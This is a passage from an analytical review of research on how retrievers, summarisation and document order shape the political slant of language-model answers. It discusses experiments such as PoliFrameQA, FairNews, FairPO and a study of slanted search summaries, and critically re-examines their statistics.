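Some of this is relevance, since a person who asks about job losses should get articles about them. The effect is also small, because even if the entire difference reached the answer, it would move the answer by no more than 0.045 on a scale from −1 to 1. A leading question probably affects the answer more by influencing the model directly than by changing which sources are retrieved.

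A retriever can also favour one side when the question is neutral. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested the widely used embedder GTE-base on a collection with equal numbers of liberal and conservative statements. For 200 neutral questions, the top result was liberal 56% of the time, a slant of −0.12, which could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues measured a slant of −0.43 for the same embedder on a different collection of political documents. Their figure also reflects which documents that collection contained, which may explain much of the difference.

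### Subjects with few sources

A retriever can choose from thousands of pages on the minimum wage. A campaign that publishes 20 more will change little unless those pages match common questions unusually well. But suppose only five independent pages discuss a local official and a campaign adds 20 hostile ones. A retriever that picks ten pages must take at least five from the campaign. If the independent pages are neutral, the retrieved set leans at least 0.5 against the official. Similarity scores don't reveal the campaign, because they reflect a page's subject and wording, not who wrote it or why.

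Commercial search engines also use other signals, such as a site's reputation. This may partly explain why Greene and Shapiro found that leading chatbots cite Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier studies had suggested. But a low average citation rate across many questions can hide a few subjects on which planted pages have almost no competition. The high quality ratings in Yang's audit offer limited reassurance because they cover only news outlets, and about 10% of all citations in the audit went to social media, where anyone can post.

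### Changing the retriever while keeping the model fixed

Kim and colleagues built their own systems and replaced one part at a time, so they could separate the effect of the sources from the effect of the model. An audit of a finished product cannot do this. They began with GTE-base, a retriever with 109 million parameters, and trained it on 600 political questions to place each question closer to conservative documents and further from liberal ones. They produced 60 retrievers for the political task by varying the amount of training and blending some versions with the original.

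They then paired each of 20 retrievers, spanning the full range of slants, with six language models: three sizes of Llama 3.1, two sizes of Gemma 2, and Mistral 7B. For each of the 200 forced-choice questions, the retriever supplied one document from a collection of social media posts, news articles, congressional newsletters and similar texts.

One question was about the government's role in the move to renewable energy. The original retriever found a passage calling for government purchasing to support clean energy, and Llama 8B chose the statement in favour of public investment. A retrained retriever found a passage setting out the Republican case for free markets in energy. With this passage, Llama 8B switched to the free-market statement, but Gemma 9B still chose public investment.

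The formula R = s × E + L + ε relates the slant of the whole system's answers (R) to the retriever's slant (E) and the model's own (L). E is the average slant of the top document retrieved for each question, s is the share of any change in E that reaches R, and ε is the error. GPT-4o-mini labelled the slant of each document. In a check on 100 documents, its labels matched human labels 60% of the time, and the human labellers agreed with one another only 64% of the time, so E is a noisy measurement.

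In all six models, R rose in a roughly straight line as the retriever became more conservative. The pattern also appeared with a second embedder and a different collection of documents. The slope varied widely between models, and a strong slant of its own did not make a model resistant to the retriever's influence. Without documents, Mistral was far more liberal than either Gemma model, yet it responded more to what the retriever supplied.

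The original retriever's slant was −0.43, between those of Llama 405B (−0.81) and Gemma 9B (−0.14) without documents. Both models moved towards the retriever's slant when given its documents, with Llama becoming less liberal (−0.47) and Gemma more liberal (−0.25).

### Why the two slants do not simply add up

The formula fits the Llama result poorly. Since E is negative, s × E is zero or negative for any slope between 0 and 1. Without the error term ε, adding liberal documents to a model at −0.81 could only leave it there or make it more liberal. To reach −0.47, ε must be at least 0.34, which is its value if the slope is zero. If the slope is 0.5, ε must be about 0.56.

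The same calculation gives the four strongly liberal models minimum errors of 0.29 to 0.39. Random noise would not push all four towards the centre by such similar amounts. Kim and colleagues attribute ε to factors such as the quality and relevance of the documents, but its consistency suggests that the formula omits a systematic effect.

A weighted average describes both cases more naturally. It is an illustration and not part of their paper:

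R = w × E + (1 − w) × L

Here w is the weight on the documents, and the model's own slant has weight 1 − w. The documents' slant is −0.43 in both of these examples, and neither needs an error term. For Llama 405B, a weight of 0.89 gives 0.89 × (−0.43) + 0.11 × (−0.81) = −0.47. For Gemma 9B, a weight of 0.38 gives 0.38 × (−0.43) + 0.62 × (−0.14) = −0.25.

This fit proves little by itself, since any result between E and L can be matched by choosing the right weight. The experiments with other retrievers provide a real test. If the weighted average were correct, w would equal the slope of the line relating R to E.

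Two published results give an estimate of that slope. Llama 405B's answers scored −0.47 with a retriever at −0.43, and 0 (balanced) with a retriever at 0.04. R and E both rose by 0.47, which gives a slope of 1.00. The table shows the same calculation for the other models.

| Model | Alone (L) | With documents (R) | Weight that fits | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 405B | −0.81 | −0.47 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
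| Llama 70B | −0.89 | −0.50 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Llama 8B | −0.85 | −0.50 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.81 | −0.52 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.14 | −0.25 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The models rank in the same order by weight as by slope. The weights are close to the slopes for the two larger Llamas but clearly too high for Llama 8B and Mistral. With a weight of 0.60, the average would put Llama 8B at −0.60, but its observed score was −0.50, so some of its move towards the centre must have come from something other than the slant of the documents.

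The wording of the prompts is a likely cause. The basic instruction was to "choose the best answer", and prompts with a document added "based on the CONTEXT". L and R therefore come from slightly different tasks, and a model that follows the second instruction will set aside some of its own preference regardless of the document's content. Kim and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on documents because they are better at following instructions, which fits the steep slope for Llama 405B. Giving the models irrelevant documents under the same instruction would show how much of the change comes from the wording.

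### Refusals that look like neutrality

Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues, in *ReFaRAG*, found the same straight-line pattern without retraining an embedder. For each question, they retrieved the best match from a liberal collection and the best match from a conservative one, then picked one of the two at random. They could set the slant directly by changing the odds. For example, a 70% chance of picking the conservative document gives an expected E of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

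The researchers also recorded how often models declined to choose. Gemma 9B refused 85.5% of the 200 questions without a document and 8% with one. They suggest that the model may treat the document as a sign of what the user thinks, or that the added text weakens the effect of the training that taught it to decline.

Refusals count as zero in the slant score, so a model that refuses every question would appear neutral. Gemma's score without documents was −0.145, which means it made 29 more liberal choices than conservative ones across 200 questions. Gemma answered only 29 of those questions, so it must have chosen the liberal statement every time.

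The 2026 follow-up by the same group used new questions and found a similar pattern. Dividing each score by the share of questions answered gives the slant of only the answers the models gave. The retriever's own slant was −0.12.

| Model | Refused without documents | Slant alone, all questions | Slant alone, answered questions | Slant with one document, answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
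| Llama 8B | 0% | −0.72 | −0.72 | −0.30 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.32 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.5% | −0.23 | −0.65 | −0.32 |
| Gemma 9B | 89% | −0.10 | −0.91 | −0.20 |

If refusals count as zero, the document appears to make Mistral and Gemma more liberal. Among the questions they answered, it made them much less liberal, and all four models ended up between their own slant and the retriever's, as a weighted average would predict. The second comparison also has a weakness, because the few questions Gemma answered without documents may be ones where the liberal statement seemed uncontroversial.

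This casts some doubt on Kim and colleagues' result for Gemma. They compared the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A and B, so refusals could not directly lower the scores. But if Gemma's most likely reply was a refusal, its preference between two unlikely letters may be a poor guide to its views. It is well established that documents reduced the slant of the strongly liberal models, but less certain that the same documents made Gemma more slanted.

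### Several documents at once

Most deployed systems read more than one document. Zhao and colleagues extended the formula to two, three and five documents by giving each position in the list its own slope:

R = s₁ × E₁ + s₂ × E₂ + … + L + ε

Researchers varied the slant at each position separately, fitted the slopes, and predicted the results for combinations they had left out of the fit. On political questions, the predictions explained 90% to 99% of the variation, depending on the model and the number of documents.

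Documents at the top of the list influenced Llama and Gemma most, while the influence on Qwen was spread more evenly across positions. Two systems that retrieve the same five documents could therefore produce answers with different slants if they rank the documents differently. Each position had less influence as the number of documents grew.

Adding documents did not consistently reduce the models' own slant. Llama's score went from −0.30 with one document to −0.25 with five, while Qwen's went from −0.32 to −0.42, closer to its score of −0.80 with no documents. Citing many sources therefore does not guarantee that they influence an answer more than the model's own slant does.

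The formula treats each document's effect as independent of the others. That is reasonable for this experiment, where the documents were short statements of opinion. But real articles often respond to one another, and when an article rebuts the one above it, adding their separate slopes could miss the effect of the rebuttal.

### When documents dominate

On some questions, the retrieved documents almost entirely determine the model's answer. The same researchers asked models to choose between a man and a woman who both fitted a description, such as Plato and Susanne Langer for a philosopher whose work had an impact. A score of −1 means always choosing the man. Without documents, Llama was almost balanced, at −0.07. The collection of biographies contained far more men than women, and the retriever's top result was about a man often enough to give it a score of −0.80. With one document, Llama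 also scored −0.80.

Qwen's score went from −0.26 to −0.79. Mistral refused every question without documents, but scored −0.78 when given one. In these systems, the gender skew of the answers came almost entirely from the retrieved text.

Kim and colleagues found that all six of their models responded more to documents about men and women than to political ones. They suggest that developers have trained models to avoid older forms of gender bias, such as linking occupations with pronouns, but not to balance the names of public figures. A model with no firm preference is more easily swayed by the document it receives. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments by Hu and colleagues in which even a small amount of biased material in the document collection significantly influenced a system's answers.

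### Correcting an answer through its sources

Because the answers change with the retriever, a developer could look for a retriever that brings R to zero. For five of the six models that Kim and colleagues tested, this retriever leaned conservative, with a slant ranging from 0.04 for Llama 405B to 0.53 for Mistral. The sixth, Gemma 27B, needed a retriever with a slant of −0.22.

Because of the models' own slant, a perfectly balanced retriever would have left most of these systems leaning liberal. Based on the estimated slopes, Llama 8B would score about −0.24 and Mistral about −0.29 with a retriever at zero.

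When the researchers picked one of the top eight documents at random, the slant barely changed, because most of those eight were liberal. Retraining the retriever worked better and reduced search performance modestly at most. On standard search tests, the score for ranking a relevant document first fell from 0.526 to 0.481 for the retriever that balanced Llama 8B and did not fall for the one that balanced Gemma 27B. No retriever in the experiment could balance Qwen 2 7B, because its slant was so strong and it responded so little to documents.

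Zhao and colleagues corrected the slant by choosing documents separately for each question. Their method takes the 20 most relevant candidates, predicts the slant that each selection would produce, and looks for the most relevant selection that keeps the overall score within 0.1 of zero. With five documents, it moved Qwen's score from −0.42 to −0.04 and Mistral's from −0.37 to 0.08. With two documents, it overshot for Qwen, moving the score from −0.38 to 0.14. It barely changed Gemma's results because the fitted formula wrongly predicted that Gemma's answers were already close enough to balance.

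However, a score of zero is a weak form of balance because opposite slants on different subjects can cancel out, as in a political-compass score. The correction also depends on the model. A retriever that balances Mistral would push Llama 405B well to the right, so a company that replaced its model would need to measure the slopes again. Users who checked the citations would find sources deliberately chosen to lean one way.

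These experiments used models from 2024, and the main results of Kim and colleagues rest on a single retrieved document. Like other forced-choice tests, the experiments don't measure how a model uses the material it retrieves. In a paragraph about the minimum wage, a model could cite a conservative article's estimate of job losses but reject the article's conclusion, or accept the conclusion and leave out the estimate.

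## Which facts and viewpoints survive summarisation

A system has to leave out most of the content of the documents it fetches. In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) had 13 open models summarise groups of news articles about the same event. The summaries kept only about 7% to 10% of the names in the articles, such as those of people, organisations and places.

Choosing what to keep can mislead readers even if every statement is true. Suppose a town raises its minimum wage, and a year later the sources report five facts:

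- Restaurant jobs in the town fell by 2%.
- Restaurant jobs in neighbouring towns, which kept the old wage, fell by 3%.
- Restaurant workers' weekly pay rose by 6%.
- Two well-known restaurants closed.
- Both owners had announced the closures before the council voted on the wage.

An answer that includes two of five facts could use any of ten pairs. One such answer is "After the town raised its minimum wage, restaurant jobs fell by 2% and two well-known restaurants closed." Most readers would conclude that the higher wage led to job losses, although the answer omits the figure for neighbouring towns and the timing of the announcements, which weaken that conclusion.

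To measure this kind of skew, Lai and colleagues built PoliFrameQA, a benchmark of questions about US political news published in November 2026. It records the facts each answer could have included.

### How PoliFrameQA labels facts

The researchers started with 3,066 sets of three articles from AllSides, a website that collects left, centre and right coverage of the same story. GPT-4o mini wrote one question for each set and checked that each article alone contained enough information to answer it. This left 1,907 questions. Differences between the answers should therefore come from which facts they include. The articles are short excerpts, averaging 87 words.

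GPT-4o mini then answered each question three times, using one article each time. Another model, Gemma 3 27B, split these reference answers into single facts that make sense on their own, such as "Dan Bishop had a narrow victory in the North Carolina special election."

A fact counted as shared if the reference answer from either of the other two sides also expressed it, and as one-sided otherwise. A detector then estimated whether people would call each one-sided fact informationally biased, meaning that its inclusion or emphasis could sway readers when compared with the other sides' accounts. The average reference answer had 12.5 facts, of which 8.2 were shared, 3.4 were one-sided but neutral and 0.9 were biased.

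To check the detector, the researchers had people judge 594 one-sided facts, usually five people per fact. All five annotators called "Netanyahu is 70 years old" neutral and "Rod Blagojevich undermined democracy" biased. Overall, the annotators agreed moderately with each other, scoring 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The detector's agreement with the majority was 0.45, compared with 0.35 for a single annotator against the rest.

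The number of facts labelled as biased depends heavily on the detector's cutoff. Lowering it from 0.30 to 0.25 would add 1,731 facts to the roughly 5,200 already labelled, an increase of a third. Comparisons between models are more reliable because the same cutoff applies to every model. The label also covers both loaded judgements, such as the statement about Blagojevich, and neutral statements that mislead because of what accompanies them, such as the job figures in the example above.

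### Coverage, BiasRatio and SBias

Each tested system reads all three articles and writes one answer, which the researchers also split into facts. Suppose the reference answers contain 20 distinct unbiased facts, one biased fact from the left and two from the right. The system's answer has 16 facts, including ten of the unbiased facts and one biased fact from each side.

| Measure | Definition | Result in the example |
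|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of the distinct non-biased facts that the answer includes | 10 of 20, or 50% |
| BiasRatio | Biased facts as a share of all facts in the answer | 2 of 16, or 12.5% |
| SBias | Share of one side's biased facts that the answer includes | Left 1 of 1, or 100%; right 1 of 2, or 50% |

If the same two biased facts appeared in an answer of 32 statements, its BiasRatio would halve and its SBias would stay the same. A low BiasRatio therefore does not show that a model filtered anything out.

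The next table gives the results for two model families on 500 of the questions.

| Model | Coverage | BiasRatio | SBias left | SBias centre | SBias right | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 44.7% | 7.9% | 51.2% | 51.7% | 57.9% | 125 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.9% | 11.8% | 41.1% | 47.4% | 45.7% | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37.9% | 12.0% | 46.3% | 50.5% | 53.9% | 75 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 54.0% | 10.0% | 59.8% | 61.0% | 59.6% | 94 |
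| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38.7% | 11.5% | 46.3% | 53.0% | 55.8% | 73 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 37.3% | 9.0% | 54.3% | 65.6% | 61.7% | 97 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 37.8% | 10.0% | 55.1% | 64.0% | 58.2% | 85 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 35.0% | 10.0% | 50.8% | 65.1% | 63.5% | 93 |

In every setting Lai and colleagues tested, answers reproduced 41% to 69% of a side's biased facts. Newer models did no better on BiasRatio, which stayed at 10.0% from Qwen 2 7B to Qwen 3 8B and rose from Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 8B. Models about ten times larger reproduced 3 to 12.5 percentage points more of each side's biased facts. Each SBias figure has a margin of error of 5 to 6 points, so the smaller increases could be chance. The largest model tested has 72 billion parameters, so these results may not hold for today's leading models.

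Llama 2 7B has the lowest BiasRatio, which the researchers attribute mainly to its producing fewer facts. But its answers have the highest word counts in the table, which suggests that it produced more facts and so spread the biased ones among more statements.

### Attempts to reduce the bias

The researchers tried four remedies on Llama 2 7B and Qwen 2 7B. Two changed only the prompt. One added a short request for neutrality, and the other defined left, centre and right reporting and told the model to balance them. The other two remedies were preference optimisation methods, DPO and PPO, which rewarded answers that reproduced fewer biased facts. The researchers tested PPO only on Llama.

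For Qwen, the prompts reduced BiasRatio from 10.0% to about 7%, and DPO reduced it to 2.4%. Coverage also fell, from 54.0% to between 43% and 45% with the prompts and to 20.6% with DPO. The share of each side's biased facts that survived summarisation seldom improved. DPO raised it for all three sides in both models, and only the balancing prompt on Qwen lowered it for all three, by 2 to 5 points.

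Lai and colleagues conclude that the remedies lowered bias mainly by making models say less. The drop in Coverage supports this, but shorter answers cannot explain the lower BiasRatio under DPO, because repeating roughly as many biased facts in fewer statements raises the ratio. The DPO answers may have contained many statements that matched nothing in the reference answers, or the two averages may weight questions too differently to be compared. Counting the statements in those answers would help decide between these explanations. In either case, none of the remedies removed biased facts while keeping the other information.

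### Whether the models amplify bias or only pass it on

The benchmark's paper claims, as part of what it calls "selective amplification", that models reproduce biased facts from some sides more often than those from others. On the full set of questions, four models reproduced biased facts from the right more often than those from the centre.

| Model | Right minus centre, in points | 95% confidence interval |
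|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | +3.1 | −1.3 to +7.5 |
| TxGemma 9B | +2.7 | −1.6 to +7.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | +1.8 | −2.7 to +6.1 |
| Qwen 2 7B | +0.9 | −3.5 to +5.3 |

The evidence does not support a stable preference for any side. Every interval includes zero, and Lai and colleagues acknowledge that no single model's gap is significant. The four models agree on the direction, but they answered the same questions and were scored with the same labels, so they are not four independent tests. The researchers also acknowledge that the favoured side changes between generations. When they generated new answers to 100 questions, DeepSeek's gap went from +11.0 points to −10.1 in one run and −6.1 in another. In the earlier table, four of the six newer models reproduced the centre's biased facts most often.

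The other claim, that biased facts make up a larger share of the answers than of the sources, depends largely on how duplicate facts are counted. Biased facts are about 5,200 of the 71,400 reference facts, or 7.3%, and between 7.6% and 12.0% of the facts in answers from unmodified models. But the reference count includes a shared fact once for every article that reports it, while a summary would normally state it once. Merging duplicates reduces the number of non-biased facts by about 40%, from 66,200 to roughly 39,700. Biased facts then make up 5,200 of 44,900 source facts, or 11.6%, and the biased share of most answers is at or below that figure.

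One comparison suggests amplification. The six newer models included 35% to 39% of the non-biased facts but 41% to 66% of each side's biased ones. This may partly reflect how the researchers matched facts, since a broad claim such as "the approach may be controversial" is easier to find in a paraphrase than an exact figure. A fairer test would compare biased facts with neutral facts that also appear in only one article. Answers clearly inherit biased facts, because the researchers counted those facts directly, but whether the facts become more prominent depends on the baseline.

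### When the slant is in the wording

Summarising removes some of the slant that comes from a text's tone. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) tested the summary features built into Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet. They collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 articles from 15 American outlets and had a language model rate the slant of each text from far left to far right.

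Summaries were less slanted than the original for about 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones. Summaries of neutral articles were neutral 95% of the time. Summarising reduced slant much more often than it introduced it, but about two-thirds of slanted articles received summaries that were no more neutral. The gap between left and right was wider for Edge than for the others, with slant reduced in 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones.

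The summaries also neutralised 41.2% of the articles favourable to Republicans but only 22.6% of the critical ones. The originals included 4,203 critical articles and 835 favourable ones, a ratio of 5 to 1. At those rates of neutralisation, about 3,250 critical and 490 favourable stances would survive, raising the ratio to 6.6 to 1, before counting the few neutral articles that gained a stance.

Xia and colleagues suggest that this may simply reflect how the articles express their stances. For instance, a summary can drop an admiring adjective more easily than the news of an indictment. Their ratings cover tone and stance, so an article that misleads through its choice of facts could be rated neutral both before and after summarising.

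Summaries can change a source's framing in either direction. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) tested older models and found that 14.5% to 34.5% of summaries changed the framing of their source, depending on the model. In summaries of news interviews, neutral framing became negative nearly as often as negative framing became neutral.

### Combining several news outlets

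Huang and colleagues built FairNews to test summaries of several complete articles at once. It contains 742 articles about 181 events, each covered by at least one outlet from the left, one from the centre and one from the right. The researchers tested three families of open models, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on five measures. The table shows which size in each family did best when given a simple request for a summary.

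| Measure | What it captures | Gemma 3 | Llama 3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Fairness | Gap between the most and least represented leanings | 12B | 1B | 72B |
| Ratio Fairness | Difference between the mix of leanings in the sources and in the summary | 4B | 8B | 32B |
| Neutralisation | Share of sentences with a neutral tone | 12B | 8B | 72B |
| Entity Coverage | Share of names in the sources that the summary keeps | 12B | 8B | 7B and 32B |
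| Entity Sentiment | Change in tone towards the most frequent names | 12B | 8B | 7B |

Huang and colleagues conclude that medium-sized models are fairest. Their results support this for Gemma and Llama, where one medium-sized model leads on four of the five measures. The results are more mixed for Qwen, whose largest model comes first on two measures and last on Ratio Fairness.

Gemma 12B does best in its family on Equal Fairness and worst on Ratio Fairness. This is odd because the most common kind of event has three articles, one from each leaning, so a summary split evenly between them would satisfy both standards. Some of the apparent trade-off may therefore come from how the researchers measure each one. A classifier labels each sentence as left, centre or right for Equal Fairness, but for Ratio Fairness they use its confidence in each label for the whole summary.

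In a separate test with balanced sources, only 4% to 22% of the summaries' content counted as centrist, compared with an expected 33%. Most models over-represented right-leaning content. The researchers interpret this as a bias towards partisan views. However, they used outlet ratings to measure the sources' leanings and the classifier to measure the summaries' leanings. A classifier that rarely labels any text as centrist would produce the same result from fair summaries. Running it on the original articles would show how much of the gap it creates.

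They also tried four prompts meant to reduce bias. The most consistent results came from step-by-step instructions to identify the different viewpoints, represent them in proportion and add no opinions. Telling the models which way each outlet leaned made the summaries worse. In all three model families, debiasing prompts also reduced the share of names that summaries kept. They barely changed the tone towards those names.

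Having the largest model in each family choose the fairest of several summaries did not work consistently. It improved Ratio Fairness for Gemma but worsened most of Gemma's other scores. It improved Equal Fairness for Llama and made little difference for Qwen.

### The order of the sources

If a model focuses most on the first document it reads, a retriever's ranking can affect the summary even when the retrieved documents cover every side. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (Ma, 2025) tested this with 40 sets of news articles about abortion. Each set had one article supporting abortion rights, one opposing them and one neutral. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised each set in all six possible orders, with instructions to represent all sides fairly.

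The summaries were closer in meaning to whichever article came first. Articles in the first position scored 0.02 to 0.04 higher on BERTScore, which compares words in context, and position explained about 4% to 7% of the variation in scores. Two other measures, which track shared wording and factual support, showed no significant effect of position.

Huang and colleagues found no significant effect of order in any of 195 comparisons. If the tests were independent, chance alone would produce about ten significant results, so finding none may mean that the tests were insensitive. They also looked for changes in fairness scores, whereas Ma measured closeness to each article. A summary could take more of its content from the first article without changing its political classification.

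A small advantage for the first article is plausible, particularly since Zhao and colleagues found that documents at the top of the list had the most influence on the answers of two model families. Every PoliFrameQA prompt presented the articles in the order left, centre, right, so any difference between the political sides in its results could partly be due to the order of the articles. Shuffling them would separate the two effects.

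### Training models to cover groups evenly

In *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025) developed a training method called FairPO. They applied it to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using three kinds of text: product reviews, tweets labelled by political leaning, and tweets for or against a given position.

FairPO measures fairness in two ways: Equal Coverage for a single summary and Coverage Parity across several. Suppose a summary covers left-leaning tweets with a probability of 0.5 and right-leaning ones with a probability of 0.3, and there are equally many of each. The average is 0.4 and each side is 0.1 away from it, so the summary's Equal Coverage score is 0.1, where 0 is perfectly fair. A second summary that favours the right by the same amount also scores 0.1. Coverage Parity measures whether the same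 side is repeatedly under-represented. The biases of these two summaries cancel out, so their joint Coverage Parity score is 0.

To create training examples, the researchers have a model summarise a set of documents and identify which group it covers too much and which too little. They remove documents equal to 10% of the set from the over-represented group and generate a second summary. They do the same with the under-represented group to get a third. They use the fairest of the three as the preferred response and the least fair as the rejected one. Training gives more weight to preferred summaries that help a group the model has been under-representing.

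Averaged over the three kinds of text, Coverage Parity scores fell by 62% to 73%, while Equal Coverage scores fell by only 12% to 21%. Most individual summaries therefore remained nearly as uneven as before, but they favoured the same groups less consistently. This helps someone who reads many summaries more than someone who reads one. The gains were smaller on political tweets, where Equal Coverage scores fell by 6% to 11%.

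People compared 30 pairs of product-review summaries and judged FairPO's summary fairer in 18 pairs and ordinary DPO's fairer in nine. Automated evaluation showed no loss of quality from FairPO, whereas prompting models to be fair often made their summaries worse. Quality needs a separate check because a summary that covered nothing would also score a perfect 0 for Equal Coverage. FairPO is the most promising remedy here, although nobody has tested whether it reduces the biased facts measured in PoliFrameQA.

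### Minority views in public consultations

Governments and citizens' assemblies can use language models to summarise thousands of comments. The most extensive test of what happens to unusual opinions in such summaries is *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), which collected written opinions from 3,000 Americans, 300 on each of ten questions, and had 18 models summarise them.

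Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and rated how well a summary represented it. The researchers trained a small model on these ratings, then used it to score every summary against every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. To find minority opinions, they converted each opinion into a list of numbers and picked out the opinions that were unusual among those with the same stance or theme.

These opinions scored about 0.036 lower than the rest. Randomly chosen groups of the same size scored only 0.001 lower, so group size does not explain the gap. The gap appeared in all 18 models, with each model's average between 0.031 and 0.040. For comparison, the best and worst models' overall scores differed by 0.072.

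The researchers collected 1,000 more opinions on two of the questions and asked people whether their view differed from most Americans'. Those who said yes scored up to 0.08 lower on tariffs and about 0.02 lower on how AI had changed their lives. This group barely overlapped with the one a computer had identified. Many people who felt they were in a minority had written fairly common opinions, while someone who used AI to help ferment kombucha gave an unusual answer but didn't consider it a minority view.

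A policymaker loses nothing if a summary leaves out kombucha, but might if it leaves out a rare argument about tariffs. The computer's method searches for unusual reasons within each side, so its results show that summaries lose rare reasons, not that they leave out one side. The scoring model's ratings had a correlation of only about 0.5 with people's own, and the model may be worse at recognising unusual opinions. There were no human-written summaries to compare against, so it is unclear whether language models lose more of these views than human officials would.

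Counting supporters and opponents is easier for language models than preserving their arguments. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,260 public comments on a US proposal about what food shops must stock to accept food-assistance benefits. All four correctly identified support or opposition in 93% to 96% of the comments in a test sample. But when the models named the main argument of each comment, they produced between 137 and 237 different themes on average.

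The models' lists of themes also overlapped little, averaging 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.13 for the same model with differently worded prompts. Part of the difference is vocabulary, because the comparison treats "cost" and "expense" as different themes. Giving the models 17 categories written by experts removed the deepest disagreements, but Najera and colleagues argue that this hides differences in interpretation without resolving them. An official would get much the same count of objectors from any of the models, but could get a different list of their reasons from each.

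Models may also favour certain kinds of argument. *DOCKET* (2026) found that 60% of the claims in model-written comments on proposed rules were about procedure, compared with 16% in people's comments. Personal experience made up only 0.8% of the models' claims. The paper predicts the same problem in summaries, but it tested models only on writing comments.

Standard quality checks can miss the loss of minority viewpoints. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) cites earlier work in which summaries suppressed these viewpoints while staying close in meaning to the source texts. A high similarity score is therefore weak evidence that a summary has kept the less common arguments.

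### When a skew disappears, persists or grows

Summarising is most likely to remove a skew that lies in emotional or partisan wording, because the model can restate the same events in plainer language. A skew in the choice of facts is more likely to persist. For example, if every source leaves out what happened to jobs in neighbouring towns, a model that relies only on those sources cannot add it. If one source includes that information, the model may keep it as important or drop it as a detail that only one article mentions.

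A skew can grow when a summary has little space and the model fills it with the most common points. For example, suppose 100 people comment on a plan to raise the minimum wage. Sixty oppose it for one of three reasons, with 20 people giving each. Forty support it for one of eight reasons, with five people giving each. A summary limited to the three most common reasons would include only opposition, while a summary of every reason would list three against the plan and eight for it.

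| What the summary lists | Reasons against | Reasons for | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three most common reasons | 3 | 0 | 100–0 |
| The most common reason on each side | 1 | 1 | 50–50 |
| All eleven reasons | 3 | 8 | 27–73 |

The first rule increases the majority's lead, the second removes it and the third reverses it, although all three summaries are accurate. If the summary also says how many people gave each reason, someone who reads only the three most common reasons can at least see that they account for just 60 of the 100 comments.

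## Whether readers move towards a slant introduced on purpose

To test whether a slanted answer changes readers' views, such as one that lists only the arguments against a higher minimum wage, researchers introduce the slant themselves and decide at random who receives it. Simply comparing people who happened to read such answers with people who didn't would not show whether the slant had an effect, because the two groups may have held different views beforehand. With random assignment and enough participants, the groups start out with similar views on average, so a later difference beyond chance is an attitude shift caused by the slant. The slants that models show by default are usually weaker and less uniform, so the results do not apply to them directly.

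### Slanted summaries on a search page

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, ran the experiment closest to everyday search. They showed 2,004 US adults a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page on a topic had the same 12 results in random order: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. About four-fifths of the participants saw a 100-word AI summary at the top or in the middle of the page. GPT-4o wrote each summary from the headlines and snippets of the 12 results, with instructions to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms.

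Everything in the summary was therefore also available to the control group elsewhere on the page. Any effect had to come from which facts the summary repeated and how prominent it made them, which is almost purely informational bias.

Participants then answered questions on six-point scales. The table shows how far each kind of summary moved the average answer compared with no summary. The figures in brackets are the shift divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary.

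| Outcome | Benefit summary | Harm summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | +0.38 (0.25) | −0.40 (−0.27) |
| Intention to use it | +0.15 (0.09) | −0.35 (−0.21) |
| Policy support | +0.06 (0.04) | −0.34 (−0.23) |

The policy questions were about restrictions, such as limits on selling raw milk. Xu and colleagues report that readers' answers moved towards the summary's stance. The signs in the table fit that finding only if a higher score means less support for restrictions.

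Attitudes differed by 0.77 points between readers of benefit summaries and readers of harm summaries. This gap is the clearest measure of the slant's effect, because both groups saw a summary and only its emphasis differed. The evidence on intentions and policy support is weaker. Xu and colleagues found an effect on both outcomes when they tested the two kinds of summary jointly, but when they tested each kind separately, only the harm summaries had a detectable effect. This does not establish that harm summaries are more persuasive than benefit summaries, since the difference between their effects could be due to chance.

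Where a summary appeared on the page affected attitudes but had no detectable effect on intentions or policy support. Harm summaries lowered attitudes by 0.26 points more at the top of the page than in the middle. The overall drop of 0.40 points is roughly the average of the effects at the two positions, so a harm summary in the middle still lowered attitudes by about 0.27 points.

People who trusted AI more showed larger shifts in intentions after either kind of summary. People who knew less about the topic responded more to benefit summaries. However, participants reported their trust and familiarity after viewing the page, so a summary they found convincing could have raised their trust.

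A weaker slant would be much harder to detect. If a default slant produced summaries with a 60–40 split, a lean of 0.2, and the effect were proportional to the lean, attitudes would shift a fifth as much as in this experiment, or about 0.05 standard deviations. Xu and colleagues calculated that they needed 400 people per group to detect an effect of 0.20. Because the required number grows with the inverse square of the effect, detecting 0.05 would take 16 times as many, or 6,400 per group.

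### Talking with a slanted chatbot

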